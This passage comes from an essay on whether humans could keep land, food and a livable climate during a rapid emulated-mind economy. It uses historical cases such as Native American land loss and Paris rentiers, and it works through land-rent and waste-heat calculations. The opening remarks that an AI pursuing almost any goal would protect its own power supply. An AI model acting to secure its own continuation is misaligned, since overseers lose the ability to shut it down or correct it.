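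Some emulations might have no wishes of their own to compete with human ones. *The Agent Economy* says that machines lack any drive to survive or prosper and that somebody else has to set their goals. This is too reassuring, because an agent pursuing almost any goal has reason to protect its power supply. But if AI workers do what their owners want, humans could pass on their own interest in a living Earth through the orders they give. Caplan is optimistic about docile emulations for the same reason, and he argues on Econlib that they would differ only modestly from other AIs.

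If the workers are obedient, the fate of the habitat depends on who owns them and what those owners compete for. A human owner needs clean air, but she gets only a tiny part of the benefit when her firm pollutes less, and she may lose customers to a dirtier rival. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, however, the robots have legal rights and their own earnings, so no human gives them orders.

Ems might not stay very human either. Bostrom imagines uploads who buy arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making from specialised modules because doing everything themselves is less efficient. Those who keep their whole minds lose out to the rest. Memories of home would have little influence in a firm assembled from such modules. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once people could build competitive human-level AI or substantially redesign minds, and that many of his conclusions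 might then no longer apply. If the era lasted only a year or two, ems who were fond of humans would have to set up protections that their successors had their own reasons to keep.

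## What history shows about owners who lost their power

Hanson's main real-world evidence is how we treat pensioners. *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* (Skenazy, 2016), a newspaper column about Hanson's 2016 debate with Caplan in New York, opens with the same comparison: we don't kill retirees for having stopped work, so robots needn't kill us when we stop. In the audience, equal numbers of people changed their minds in each direction.

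Retired people in rich countries keep their houses and shares, although younger workers are stronger and more numerous, but the law is only one of the things protecting them. Retired people also vote, and workers who robbed them would be robbing their own parents and probably their own inheritance. Most workers also expect to be old one day, whereas no em will ever turn into a biological human. Pensioners would be strong evidence for Hanson if they had kept their property without any of these advantages, but nobody can test whether they would have. The comparison also draws on countries with reliable courts in fairly peaceful decades. German savers in 1923 and Russian savers in 1992 kept their legal rights but lost most of their money to inflation.

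A better test would involve people who owned something valuable but had few votes and few relatives among the majority. Native Americans in the nineteenth century were in roughly that position.

### Treaty land in the United States

European settlers arrived in North America with royal charters to land that Native nations already held. In a 1994 article, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney asked why the two sides fought if both would rather settle. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the article, says treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which war became the usual way to settle disputes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* dates the change to the 1840s and connects it with the standing army the United States raised for the Mexican War. Until then, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or rely on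 a local militia, so they had good reason to bargain.

Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid for Native land. Comparing the number of treaties with the number of battles therefore makes land transfers in the early period look more voluntary than they were.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) shows how little protection a treaty title could give once the fighting was over. The Kiowa and Comanche held a reservation under an 1867 treaty that made any sale of their common land invalid unless three quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for a sale, which seemed to be enough because the government's agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men. But a payment roll from the following year listed 639 men aged 21 or over, and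 by that count the sale was 23 signatures short. The tribes also complained that interpreters had promised $2.50 an acre for land that the agreement priced at about $1.

Congress approved the sale anyway in 1900, in a section added to a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. The president opened the land to settlers while the tribes' lawsuit was still on appeal. The Court then ruled against them, holding that Congress had full authority over tribal property, whatever the treaty required, and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith.

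Courts treated individual deeds differently. In 1899 the U.S. Supreme Court had held that Congress couldn't disturb titles that a treaty had granted, in a case about land that one member of a tribe owned outright. This contrast supports Hanson's argument, because the safer title was the kind that settlers also held. Humans who owned the same sorts of shares and deeds as ems might hope for similar treatment.

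However, individual ownership didn't save most Native land either. The General Allotment Act of 1887, also called the Dawes Act, let the president divide reservations into family plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres. The government could buy what was left over and sell it to settlers. It held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell, and then gave her full title. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* gives these figures:

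| | Million acres |
| --- | --- |
| Native land in 1887 | 138 |
| Ceded or sold as "surplus" | 60 |
| Lost under later acts | 27 |
| Native land in 1934 | 48 |

The two losses total 87 million acres, which would leave 51 million. EBSCO instead reports 52 million acres left in 1934, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *History of Indian Land Consolidation* reports more than 90 million lost. By any of these figures, Native owners lost between 62% and 65% of their land in 47 years. The Bureau also notes that the act required no consent from the tribes or their members.

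The 27 million acres are the most instructive part for human investors, because individuals already owned much of that land. A 1902 law let heirs sell plots still in trust, and one "competent" heir could force the sale of the whole plot. From 1906 the secretary of the interior could declare an owner competent and end the trust without telling her. Her land then became taxable, and she could lose it at auction for not paying a tax she didn't know she owed. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation says some people sold because they had no other way to live. The 1887 act had given them neither farming equipment nor training, and much of the land was unsuitable for crops. By 1934, according to EBSCO, two thirds of Native Americans had no land or too little to live on.

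All this happened in a country that took settlers' property rights very seriously. Settlers went on buying, mortgaging and inheriting land with confidence, including land that Congress had just taken from Native Americans. This counts against Hanson's claim that robbing one group would endanger everyone's titles. It fits Grace's warning much better, since Native Americans were easy to identify and a separate body of law applied to them.

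Over a longer period, the record is worse. In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues compared the earliest documented lands of most tribes in the contiguous United States with their present lands. The total area has fallen by 98.9% if shared land is counted once for each tribe, and by 93.9% if it is counted only once. About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land today. The rest hold on average 2.6% of their former area, and this land tends to be hotter and drier and is less likely to have oil or gas under it. The historical areas are approximate because the researchers counted the whole of any county in which a tribe had territory, but boundary errors could hardly explain losses this large.

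The law eventually became more protective. The Bureau of Indian Affairs reports that the Supreme Court ruled in 1987, and again in 1997, that Congress could not take small inherited shares in allotted land without paying for them. In 2009 the government settled a lawsuit over mismanaged income from such land for $3.4 billion. Of that, $1.9 billion went to a fund that bought small shares from willing owners and transferred them to tribes, so the fund mostly moved land that Native people already owned. Legal title can regain some value when politics changes, but this settlement came 122 years after the 1887 allotment act, and Hanson expects the whole em era to last a year or two.

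Humans would enter an em economy in a far stronger position than the tribes were in. They would own almost everything at the start and would have written the laws, whereas many Native Americans weren't citizens until 1924. Settlers also wanted farmland above all, while ems could fit into a few cities until their economy had grown enormously. The tribes are also an obvious choice for anyone looking for a case in which titles failed, so their experience may not be typical. Farrell and colleagues include nearly all the tribes, not just the unluckiest, but their study covers only one country.

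### Rentiers in Paris

The rentiers of Paris, who lived on inherited capital, resembled Hanson's retired humans more closely. They belonged to the same nation as everyone else and lived under the same property law. In *Inherited vs self-made wealth*, Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2014) found that between 1872 and 1927 rentiers made up about 10% of Parisians and owned 70% of the city's wealth.

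Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2017), in *The End of the Rentiers*, used inheritance records from 1842 to 1957 to work out what such fortunes could buy. In the second half of the nineteenth century, the median member of the richest 1% had a capital income worth about 35 years of an average worker's wages. A family could keep this up indefinitely by following a simple rule. If its wealth W earns a return r, and wages grow at a rate g, it has to save a fraction g/r of its income, and can spend

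(r − g) · W

each year without falling behind. In practice, saving about a third was enough.

After the Second World War, someone at the same rank had a capital income of less than two years' wages, even before tax. The state had nationalised some firms and controlled rents, but it had not abolished private property. Piketty and colleagues write, "Rentiers did not disappear, they just became poor." War had destroyed some of their wealth, and inflation raised wages much faster than the value of what they owned. Returns on capital exceeded wage growth in 93% of years before 1913, but in only 43% from 1914 onwards.

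Taxes were the other cause. Around 1900 the state took less than 5% of the capital income of the top 1%, and in the 1940s and 1950s it took about half. Inheritance tax did less harm than income tax because children paid at most 25% once in a generation, and a family could make that up by saving an extra 1% of its wealth each year. Families paid income tax every year, at rates that reached 70% by the end of the Second World War.

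Piketty and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in capital incomes to taxes, but their simulations suggest that taxes mattered less for the collapse than for the failure to recover. Even without taxes, a simulated family that saves a third of its income can spend about 42 years' wages annually just before the First World War, but only 2.5 in 1951. With a savings plan chosen to even out spending across the wars, a family recovers to 24 years' wages by 1986 without taxes, but to less than 7 with them. Economists still disagree about how much weight to give each cause. Brassac (2026) notes that Piketty and his co-authors have increasingly stressed the welfare state and the rise of wages relative to capital income.

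The Paris record supports critics who expect owners to lose their wealth while keeping legal title to their property. The rentiers had votes, relatives in government and excellent lawyers, and they still lost most of their wealth. But much of it went to wars and, through taxes, to a state that had wage earners to satisfy, rather than to more productive competitors.

Rising wages helped ruin the Parisian rich. By 1957 the average Parisian estate was worth about as much in real terms as in 1842, but a worker cost almost seven times as much to hire, so the rich gave up their servants. An em economy would instead help human owners by making labour extremely cheap, and a retired human might be able to afford a very large staff.

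However, an income higher than a worker's wage would no longer guarantee comfort. In 1950, a Parisian with a yearly income of two years' wages was still better off than most of her neighbours. At the yearly em wage of $228 used earlier, the same income would be $456, less than half of what a person needs to live on $3 a day. If human owners fell as far relative to ems as the rentiers fell relative to workers, many of them couldn't feed themselves.

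The conclusion depends heavily on the dates chosen. Owners prospered without working from 1842 to 1913, as Hanson predicts, but from 1914 they were ruined within a working lifetime. France was also a battlefield in both world wars, and owners in neutral Switzerland would be a less extreme example.

### Groups that stayed rich

Owners who were ruined are easier to remember than owners to whom little happened, so we should look for examples of the second kind. French aristocrats are one. The Revolution ended their legal privileges and seized many of their estates. Yet Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal, in *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy*, found that the aristocratic share of the largest fortunes in Paris was still rising until 1857, nearly seventy years later. It then fell as industrialists and bankers built new fortunes. This closely resembles the future Hanson describes for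 humans, in which others overtake the old owners without having to take their property.

This is an imperfect example of wealth without power, because the monarchy returned in 1814 and gave aristocrats back much of their influence for some years. In 1825 it voted compensation for confiscated land. The figures also come only from people who died rich in Paris, so they omit noble families that lost everything in 1793 and never recovered, however many there were.

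White South Africans gave up their monopoly on government in 1994 and are still much richer, on average, than other South Africans. They negotiated constitutional protection for property while they still controlled the army, which supports the idea that humans should bargain early. But they also kept their qualifications and their jobs, whereas humans in an em economy would have to keep their wealth without income from work.

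Groups can also keep their rank while losing most of their money. Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal's *A Capital's Capital* followed the bequests of almost 800,000 Parisians from 1807 to 1977 and found that average real wealth varied immensely while inequality declined only slowly. A study that measures who is at the top may therefore find that the rich survived, even if they could buy far less than before. Purchasing power is the more useful measure for people who need food and land.

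### Horses, and dogs

Bostrom compares human workers with working horses, which owned nothing. Better carriages and ploughs at first made horses more useful, but cars and tractors later replaced the horses. He puts the American horse population at about 26 million in 1915 and 2 million in the early 1950s. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* thinks horses are a good answer to economists who assume that rising productivity will always raise demand for human work, because the example shows that such a relationship can break down.

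The comparison with horses is fairly good evidence about wages but weaker evidence about survival. Horses belonged to people who had to feed them, and who could stop breeding them or sell them for meat when their work no longer covered the expense. A herd whose owners stop breeding it will almost disappear within about 25 years even if none are killed, so the population figures don't show how many horses were killed. Humans decide for themselves whether to have children. They also own capital, as Bostrom points out, which might support them once they can no longer earn a living from work.

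The horse population later recovered to several million, mainly because richer Americans liked to ride. This is mildly encouraging for humans who hope that wealthy ems would support them out of affection. But the recovery came too late for the horses that had been slaughtered. It also suggests that the number of humans supported this way would depend on how many the ems wanted.

Dogs would have given a different impression. They also lost much of their work, as herders and guards, yet there are now hundreds of millions of them. According to Skenazy, Caplan argued in the 2016 debate that people had bred lovable dogs out of fierce wolves and would choose docile ems in the same way. The comparison is reassuring as long as humans stay in charge of the breeding. If ems were in charge, humans would have to hope that ems liked them as people like dogs. The wolves that nobody tamed lost most of their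 range in Europe and the United States.

### The land people leave to other species

Humanity's record with wild animals shows how a dominant population treats the habitat of creatures it doesn't need as workers. Governments now count a little over a sixth of the world's land as protected, and in 2022 they agreed to aim for 30% by 2030. But people still clear roughly ten million hectares of forest a year, an area about the size of Iceland. Citing only one of these trends would make humanity look more careful or more reckless than it is.

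The protected share of land has grown as people have become richer, which gives some support to the idea that wealthy ems would set land aside for humans. However, reserves are disproportionately on land that farmers never wanted much, such as mountains, deserts and ice. The world's largest national park is in north-east Greenland. The tribes in Farrell and colleagues' study were likewise pushed onto land that was, on average, hotter and drier than the land they had lost.

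A sixth of the Earth's land would be enough for everybody if it were ordinary land. Eight billion people would live there at about 320 per square kilometre, which is less crowded than Belgium, though Belgium imports a good deal of its food. They could not live at that density in Greenland, so whether ems left people a habitat would depend more on which land they left than on how much.

Unlike wild animals, humans can own land, hire lawyers and complain. But wild animals benefit from laws that humans pass to protect themselves. A law that keeps a river clean for a town, for example, also protects the otters in it. Ems would have little need for such laws, so humans would lose this incidental protection.

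## Whether investment income could keep land and food

Even with every law protecting human owners in force and obeyed, humans could lose their homes and fields if ems outbid them for the land.

Land rent is what a user pays for a piece of ground, apart from any building on it. It depends on what the next-highest bidder would pay for the same ground. A woman who farms her own field pays no rent, but she gives up what a tenant would have paid her, which economists call the opportunity cost of farming the field. If the best offer is $400 a year from a neighbour who wants to graze sheep, farming the field costs her $400 a year. That cost rises to $100,000 a year if an em firm offers that much to cover the field with solar panels.

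When computers are expensive, factories make more of them until the price falls. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* predicts that intelligent machines and ordinary capital can be reproduced in this way without limit. But nobody can manufacture more land. Builders can add floors to a tower, while wheat and solar panels need sunlight, and each hectare receives a limited amount. The economist Anton Korinek (2021) therefore expects the owners of land and energy to receive the long-run gains from machines that replace workers.

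The formula that Barnett uses for wages also gives the rent. If output Y depends on a fixed area of land W with exponent c, competition pays landowners a fraction c of output, so

rent per hectare = c · Y / W

Rent then rises as fast as output. In the illustrative year of monthly doubling, the economy and rents grow 4,096-fold while human wealth grows 776-fold. Humans who spend the same fraction of their income on land as before can rent only about 19% as much of it (776/4,096). That is also their share of the world's wealth at the end of the year. They can buy far more factory-made goods, but their access to anything in fixed supply, such as land, depends on their share of the world's wealth.

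Humans could spend more of their income on land, because nearly everything else would be cheap for them. If they spent a tenth of their income on land at first, they would need to spend 53% to keep renting the same land after one year. After two years, their whole income would rent only 36% of that land.

Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of income and that this fraction has historically been fairly flat, which means that payments to resource owners have grown about as fast as the economy. But the estimate includes much besides farmland, and payments for farmland have grown far more slowly. American farm rents now come to well under 1% of national income, partly because people don't eat ten times as much when they become ten times richer.

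### Cheap fields around expensive cities

Farm rents could also stay low throughout an em boom. Hanson writes in *Brain emulation economies* (2015) that real estate on Earth will eventually run out, but that ems have enormous room to grow before this matters much. He points out that a shortage of good land held back farming societies, whereas industrial societies have plenty. High rents in an em city need not make distant farmland expensive, just as Manhattan rents don't make a farm in Kansas expensive. If farm rents stayed where they are, humans could afford 776 times as much farmland after a year, which is more farmland than exists.

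Most outcomes would lie between these two cases. Suppose that farm rents grow as output raised to some power ε. After t months, the land humans can rent is multiplied by

2^((0.8 − ε)t)

With ε at 1, humans could rent 19% as much land after a year as before. With ε at 0.5, they could rent twelve times as much. The amount they can rent shrinks only if ε is above 0.8. The value of ε might be close to zero while ems are filling deserts, then exceed 1 when they start to compete for the last open land.

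Ems and their computers take up little room, so how much land they need depends mainly on their energy supply. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that very advanced technology would turn most shortages into a shortage of energy. For example, a firm with enough energy could recover metals that earlier users had scattered. If he is right, firms would want land largely to collect energy.

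### How much ground solar power would cover

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Solar farms producing 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, would need 500,000 square kilometres to supply that much, about the area of Spain. The Earth has 298 times as much land (149 million square kilometres), so energy use would have to double just over eight times before solar farms covered all of it.

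If energy use kept pace with the economy, this would take about 120 years at the present doubling time of 15 years, or about eight months with monthly doubling. Twelve doublings would require solar farms covering four times the area of Earth's entire surface. An economy that ran only on sunlight collected on Earth could not keep doubling monthly through the illustrative year unless ems learned to produce much more per unit of energy.

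The 20-terawatt figure includes heat lost in engines and power stations, so an all-electric economy could do the same work with less. But 40 watts per square metre is optimistic. American solar farms average roughly 12, because of night, clouds and the gaps between rows of panels. Reaching 40 would take better panels, packed closely in a sunny place.

| Average yield, watts per square metre | Land for 20 terawatts, square kilometres | Doublings until all land is covered |
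| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (a cloudy country) | 4 million | 5.2 |
| 12 (a typical American solar farm) | 1.7 million | 6.5 |
| 40 (the figure used here) | 500,000 | 8.2 |
| 120 (near the physical limit in average sunlight) | 170,000 | 9.8 |

The highest yield is 24 times the lowest, but it allows fewer than five extra doublings. Covering the oceans with floating panels would add fewer than two.

Farmland would probably be among the last places to fill up. Ice-free deserts and bare rock cover about 28 million square kilometres, enough for almost six doublings at 40 watts per square metre. While desert is available, a power company has little reason to pay a farmer much more than it would cost to run a longer cable to the desert. Once the deserts are full, just over two more doublings would cover the remaining land. With monthly doubling, farm rents might hardly move for five months and then soar,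 so low farmland prices early in the boom would be a poor guide to prices half a year later.

The em population that Hanson describes would still leave plenty of land. A trillion ems at 16 watts each, plus the same again for cooling, would use 32 terawatts and need 800,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Turkey. This estimate leaves out the energy used to build their hardware, but Hanson thinks that ems on reversible hardware, which recovers most of the energy that ordinary chips turn into heat, could use much less power than a human brain at the same speed.

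Better hardware may not save land for long, though. Pueyo warns of an extreme rebound effect, in which firms respond to greater efficiency by producing more and end up using as many resources as before. A Malthusian economy is especially prone to this, since lowering the cost of running an em makes it profitable to run more of them.

Nuclear power would relieve the pressure on land much more than better solar panels. If a nuclear station produces 500 watts per square metre of its site, generating 20 terawatts would take 40,000 square kilometres, about the area of Switzerland. Fusion plants might be similarly compact. Ems who used such plants would have little reason to bid for wheat fields until their economy was thousands of times larger, although heat from the plants would also limit its growth.

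### Shareholders who have to buy food

Suppose that the ems do rely on sunlight and have run out of desert. At 40 watts per square metre, a hectare produces an average of 400 kilowatts, worth about $350,000 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. If panels and maintenance cost half of that, a power company could pay up to $175,000 a year in rent. To keep the hectare growing wheat, the 14 or so people it feeds would each have to pay $12,500 a year for the land alone. That is more than eleven times what the woman on $3 a day spends on everything. The ems are poor too, but the hectare supports 12,500 of them, each paying $28 a year for power and cooling.

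A human whose $10,000 investment had grown to $7.8 million could easily buy food, but one with very little invested could not. Pueyo therefore disputes Bostrom's claim that even a minute fraction of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. He argues that if most of the growth is in virtual goods while food stays scarce, food prices will rise and a minute share of income will buy only a minute share of the food, so many people might not survive.

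*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) gives a related reason to distrust figures for total wealth. The things machines buy, such as computing, get cheaper faster than the things humans buy, so growth looks faster when it is adjusted for the prices of what machines buy. A 776-fold rise in human wealth could therefore overstate the gain to people who spend most of their money on food and housing.

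How much a person needs to retire depends heavily on the price of food. At the returns in the earlier illustration, $165 was enough to pay $3 a day indefinitely if prices stayed the same. If her living costs instead double every month along with the economy, she needs about $2,800 to get through one year, $17,700 for two years and $2.7 million for five. No sum would last forever, because her costs grow faster than her investments. Even a fund that grew as fast as the economy would run out eventually, and it would have to start with $1,095 for every year she hoped to live.

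People who still had jobs could be hurt in the same way. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* points out that if there are valuable new uses for land and energy and a worker's productivity doesn't keep up, the higher cost of housing and food amounts to a pay cut.

Pueyo's real-world example is biofuel, which he connects with recent famines. Drivers in rich countries bought fuel made from crops, and poor families had to compete with them for grain. The comparison is apt because the competition came through ordinary purchases by people who wanted energy rather than food. But economists disagree widely about how much biofuel contributed to the price rises of 2007 and 2008, and bad harvests and expensive oil also played a part. The example shows that energy users can outbid hungry people, but it is weak evidence about how often they will.

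UVA Darden's *The rise of artificially intelligent agents*, an article about Korinek's work, makes the more sweeping prediction that superintelligent entities will take a growing share of scarce resources and push the vast majority of humans below subsistence. That could well happen to people without assets once ems want farmland. It is much less likely while ems still have unused desert or run on nuclear power, because they would then spend their growing share of the world's wealth mostly on things humans don't need.

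Human income might also fall behind faster than in the illustration. Pueyo argues that firms that pay profits to households would lose to firms that reinvest everything, including firms that have no owners or belong only to other firms. He calls the role of humans living on profits "parasitic" and expects competition to make it unstable. Shareholders could replace dividends by selling a few shares of a growing firm each month, but they couldn't buy shares in a firm that has no owners. This is a long-run worry for most shareholders, because Pueyo's argument is a thought experiment about an economy with almost no political limits on markets, and Hanson's em firms still need outside investors.

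### Landowners who can refuse to sell

Someone who already owns a farm doesn't have to outbid anyone for land. They can eat what they grow, and if rents rise, they can let one field and live very well on the rest. Landowners would also keep up with the economy better than other investors if rents rose as Barnett's formula implies. Hanson included real estate in his 1994 list of things to invest in, but location would matter a great deal. Desert near an em city might become more valuable than good farmland in a rainy country.

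The farmer's main danger is the cost of keeping her land. Economists like taxes on land value partly because a tax can't reduce the amount of land. But the tax is based on what the land could earn, and she has chosen to earn less. Suppose it takes 5% of her income at first. If the value of her land rises with the economy and her income rises at the human rate, the tax takes 26% of her income after one year and 139% after two, so she would have to sell some of the farm to pay it.

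Governments can prevent this without abolishing the tax. Many American states tax farms on their value as farmland, and a state could also let the tax build up as a debt until the owner sells. Both policies give up revenue, and an electorate of ems might not want to.

Most countries also let the government force owners to sell land for a public purpose, with compensation. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private development that the city hoped would bring jobs and tax revenue. A power station for a million ems would be at least as easy to justify. The compensation could fall far short of replacing the land. If land prices double every month, a payment based on a three-month-old valuation buys an eighth of the land the owner lost.

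Even if no government forces anyone to sell, owners may break up the habitat by selling one at a time. Each seller receives the full price of her land, while her neighbours bear most of the damage. If each of 100 farmers in a village has an independent 5% chance of selling within a year, the chance that none sells is about 0.6%. The remaining farmers need wells that the new owners haven't drained, insects to pollinate many of their crops, and enough customers to keep a shop and a clinic open.

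Small plots also lose a larger share of their area to damage from neighbouring land. If heat and dust from industry spoil a strip one kilometre wide inside the boundary, a single square reserve of 100 square kilometres still has 64 square kilometres of undisturbed ground in the middle. If owners hold the same area as 25 separate, equal squares, none of it is undisturbed.

### Reserving land before prices rise

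Korinek argues that humanity is endangered in a Malthusian race with machines because things like land and energy are scarce. One remedy he lists is a "human reservation", meaning restricted property rights for humans. People might be allowed to live on the land, farm it and leave it to their children, but not sell it for other uses. That would stop owners from selling off the habitat piece by piece, but it would also prevent a poor owner from raising money on her most valuable asset. The history of allotted Native American land shows how quickly owners can lose land once a government lifts such restrictions.

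Private owners can already set up something similar. A land trust is a charity that holds land, or rights over land, for a purpose such as farming or conservation. Under a conservation easement, an owner gives up the right to build on her land, usually to a trust or a public body, and keeps the rest of her title. The easement binds later owners too. It also reduces the land's market value, and with it any tax based on that value, so it helps with holding costs as well as fragmentation.

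Easements have weaknesses that matter more as the land's other uses become more valuable. Governments can usually override them by compulsory purchase, and courts sometimes end them when conditions around the land have changed. A trust also needs money to inspect the land and sue people who break the agreement.

Trusts would do best to buy land early. If land prices rise with the economy and a trust's money grows at the human rate, waiting six months cuts the area it can buy to 44% of what it could have bought at first. Prices might rise even before the ems arrived, because investors who expected ems to need the land would start bidding for it.

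A large land reserve for humans would hardly constrain ems during a boom. A tenth of the world's land is roughly the area that now grows crops. If the economy doubled every month, leaving that much to humans would make solar farms run out of room less than five days sooner. After growth stopped, however, ems would give up a tenth of their possible solar power on land every year, and they would have much longer to reconsider the reserve.

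Stored food could protect people through a short price spike. An adult needs about 240 kilograms of wheat a year for energy. Two years' supply would last through the whole em era in Hanson's forecast and costs around $120 at recent wholesale prices. Eight billion people would need almost four billion tonnes, about a third more than the world's yearly cereal harvest. Farmers could build up this reserve over several years, partly from grain that now feeds animals. It would not protect people against a permanent rise in rents, and they would still need water and somewhere to live.

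Indoor farming saves land only if electricity is plentiful. Wheat grown under lamps could, optimistically, turn 2% of the electricity into food energy. Feeding one person would then take about 5.5 kilowatts, which costs $4,800 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. With solar farms producing 40 watts per square metre, the panels would take up about a fifth as much land as the wheat field they replaced. In a cloudy country, at 5 watts per square metre, they would take up more land than the field. Microbes that feed on hydrogen might turn 10% of the electricity into food, which would reduce the cost to about $960, but humans would still compete with ems for power.

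Moving industry off the Earth would remove the rival bidders. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth. Growiec and colleagues note that some people consider an AI economy based entirely in space likely. Hanson's fast ems would dislike long trips, but orbit is close. A signal takes about an eighth of a second to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit, which a typical em would experience as two minutes, and less than two thousandths of a second to reach one 500 kilometres up. Ems in orbit could therefore trade with ems on the ground, though the delay would make conversation awkward.

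Unless a law forced them to leave, firms would move off Earth only when rents here exceeded the extra cost of working in space. That cost would limit how far ems could push up farmland rents, but humans would have to pay rents close to that limit before firms had any reason to move.

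## How much energy use a habitable Earth can bear

A farmer who refuses every offer for her land can still lose her harvest to heat from other people's machines. Almost all the energy people use eventually turns into heat, whether it drives a lorry, lights a room or runs a computer. Winds carry that heat across property boundaries. Nobody owns the climate, so the farmer's right to keep a power station off her field doesn't extend to the heat from one built elsewhere.

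Waste heat hardly matters so far. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap 2.7 watts. Carbon dioxide would also be the first danger in an em boom that ran on coal and gas. If emissions doubled every month and stayed in the air, the concentration would reach twice its pre-industrial level within eight months. Ems could avoid that by using other sources of power, but even reactors that emit no carbon produce waste heat.

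### The planet's energy balance

The Earth loses heat almost entirely by radiating it into space. According to NASA's *CERES Radiation Balance*, its temperature stays stable over long periods only if it radiates as much energy as it absorbs. Anything that adds heat therefore warms the planet until the outgoing radiation catches up. In symbols:

F + Q = σT⁴

F is the sunlight that each square metre absorbs on average, Q is the waste heat, σ is a physical constant, and T is the temperature at which the planet radiates to space, in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. Radiation rises with the fourth power of T, so doubling the temperature would multiply the radiation by 16, and the planet can shed 1% more heat by warming a quarter of 1%.

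Without waste heat, T is about 255 kelvins, or −18°C. The ground is warmer, at about 15°C on average, because greenhouse gases let heat escape mainly from the cold air several kilometres up. If waste heat equals a fraction x of absorbed sunlight, T rises by

255 · [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1]

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, or 1.2 × 10^17 watts over its whole surface, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 2 × 10^13 watts. The Earth therefore absorbs about 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight as humans use, and human energy use would match it after 12 or 13 doublings.

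| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Warming before feedbacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 60 times | 5.9 | 0.6°C |
| 10% | 600 times | 9.2 | 6°C |
| 100% | 6,000 times | 12.6 | 48°C |

The real warming would probably be larger, because warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide, which traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, eventually warms the Earth by about 3 degrees. At that rate, the 2.4 watts in the first row would cause nearly 2 degrees of warming instead of 0.6.

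### How much warming people and crops can take

Six degrees is roughly how much the world warmed between the last ice age and the nineteenth century. Some humid places already come within a few degrees of the point at which sweating stops working, and laboratory tests suggest that even healthy young adults start to overheat at about 31°C in very humid air. People with money could stay in cooled buildings, but they would still need farmers to grow their food. Agronomists estimate that each degree of global warming cuts wheat yields by about 6% and maize yields by about 7% if farmers don't adapt. If those losses added up, 6 degrees of warming would reduce wheat yields by about a third and maize yields by about two fifths. The estimates come from much smaller temperature changes, so the true losses could be smaller or larger, depending on how far north farmers could move and how often heat struck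 while crops were flowering.

At 48 degrees of warming, the average temperature at ground level would be above 60°C. Nobody could farm outdoors or live there for long.

Balbi and Lingam estimate how much warming would make a planet like ours uninhabitable. They use the same energy balance, but apply the formula directly to the ground at 288 kelvins, which gives slightly more warming than the table. They compare the result with three thresholds. One group of ecologists found that rapid warming of about 6 degrees might collapse biodiversity worldwide, because species depend on one another. At about 12 degrees, heat stress could make large regions uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 degrees, the planet enters a "moist greenhouse", in which so much water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that the oceans gradually escape into space.

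They assume that energy use grows by 1%, 2% or 3% a year, starting at the level of 1800. Starting their equation at today's level instead gives these waiting times:

| Warming | Doublings from today | At 1% a year | At 2% a year | At 3% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6°C | 9.0 | 630 years | 315 years | 210 years |
| 12°C | 10.1 | 700 years | 350 years | 235 years |
| 42°C | 12.1 | 840 years | 425 years | 285 years |

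Energy use would need to double only about three times to go from harming ecosystems to causing the loss of the oceans. If a heat limit is wrong by a factor of two, the date of reaching it shifts by only one doubling time, so errors in the model matter less than they might seem to. When Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with a detailed climate simulation of the United States and western Europe, the formula gave at least 0.36 degrees of warming and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54.

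Their other calculation is less reliable. It estimates how much energy a civilisation could use before its planet left the habitable zone, the range of sunlight in which water stays liquid. The published answer works out at less than 10^15 watts, which by their own formula would warm the Earth by well under a degree. It also implies a habitable zone only about one watt per square metre wide. The real width is several hundred, so a mistake in units seems likely. Correcting it would add about 700 years to the maximum lifetimes they calculate for growth of 1% a year. The temperature thresholds in the table don't depend on that step.

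### The same doublings in a year

Energy supply grew 1.7% in 2025. At that rate, nine doublings would take about 370 years, so people today could treat waste heat as a problem for distant descendants. Hanson's em economy doubles every month. If energy use doubles with it, waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight in the sixth month, 10% in the tenth and 100% in the thirteenth, all within an era of one or two years.

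The sea would delay the warming. If energy use doubled monthly, the accumulated waste heat would not be enough to warm the top 70 metres of the ocean by 6 degrees until about the 13th month, some four months later than in the table. Land would warm sooner, especially near the machines. The delay could also lead people to underestimate the danger. By the time the upper ocean was 6 degrees warmer, waste heat would already exceed absorbed sunlight, and the planet would eventually warm by about 60 degrees unless somebody switched the machines off.

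Switching off the reactors and computers would at least work quickly. They stop adding heat almost as soon as they stop running, whereas carbon dioxide from a power station goes on trapping heat for centuries after the station closes.

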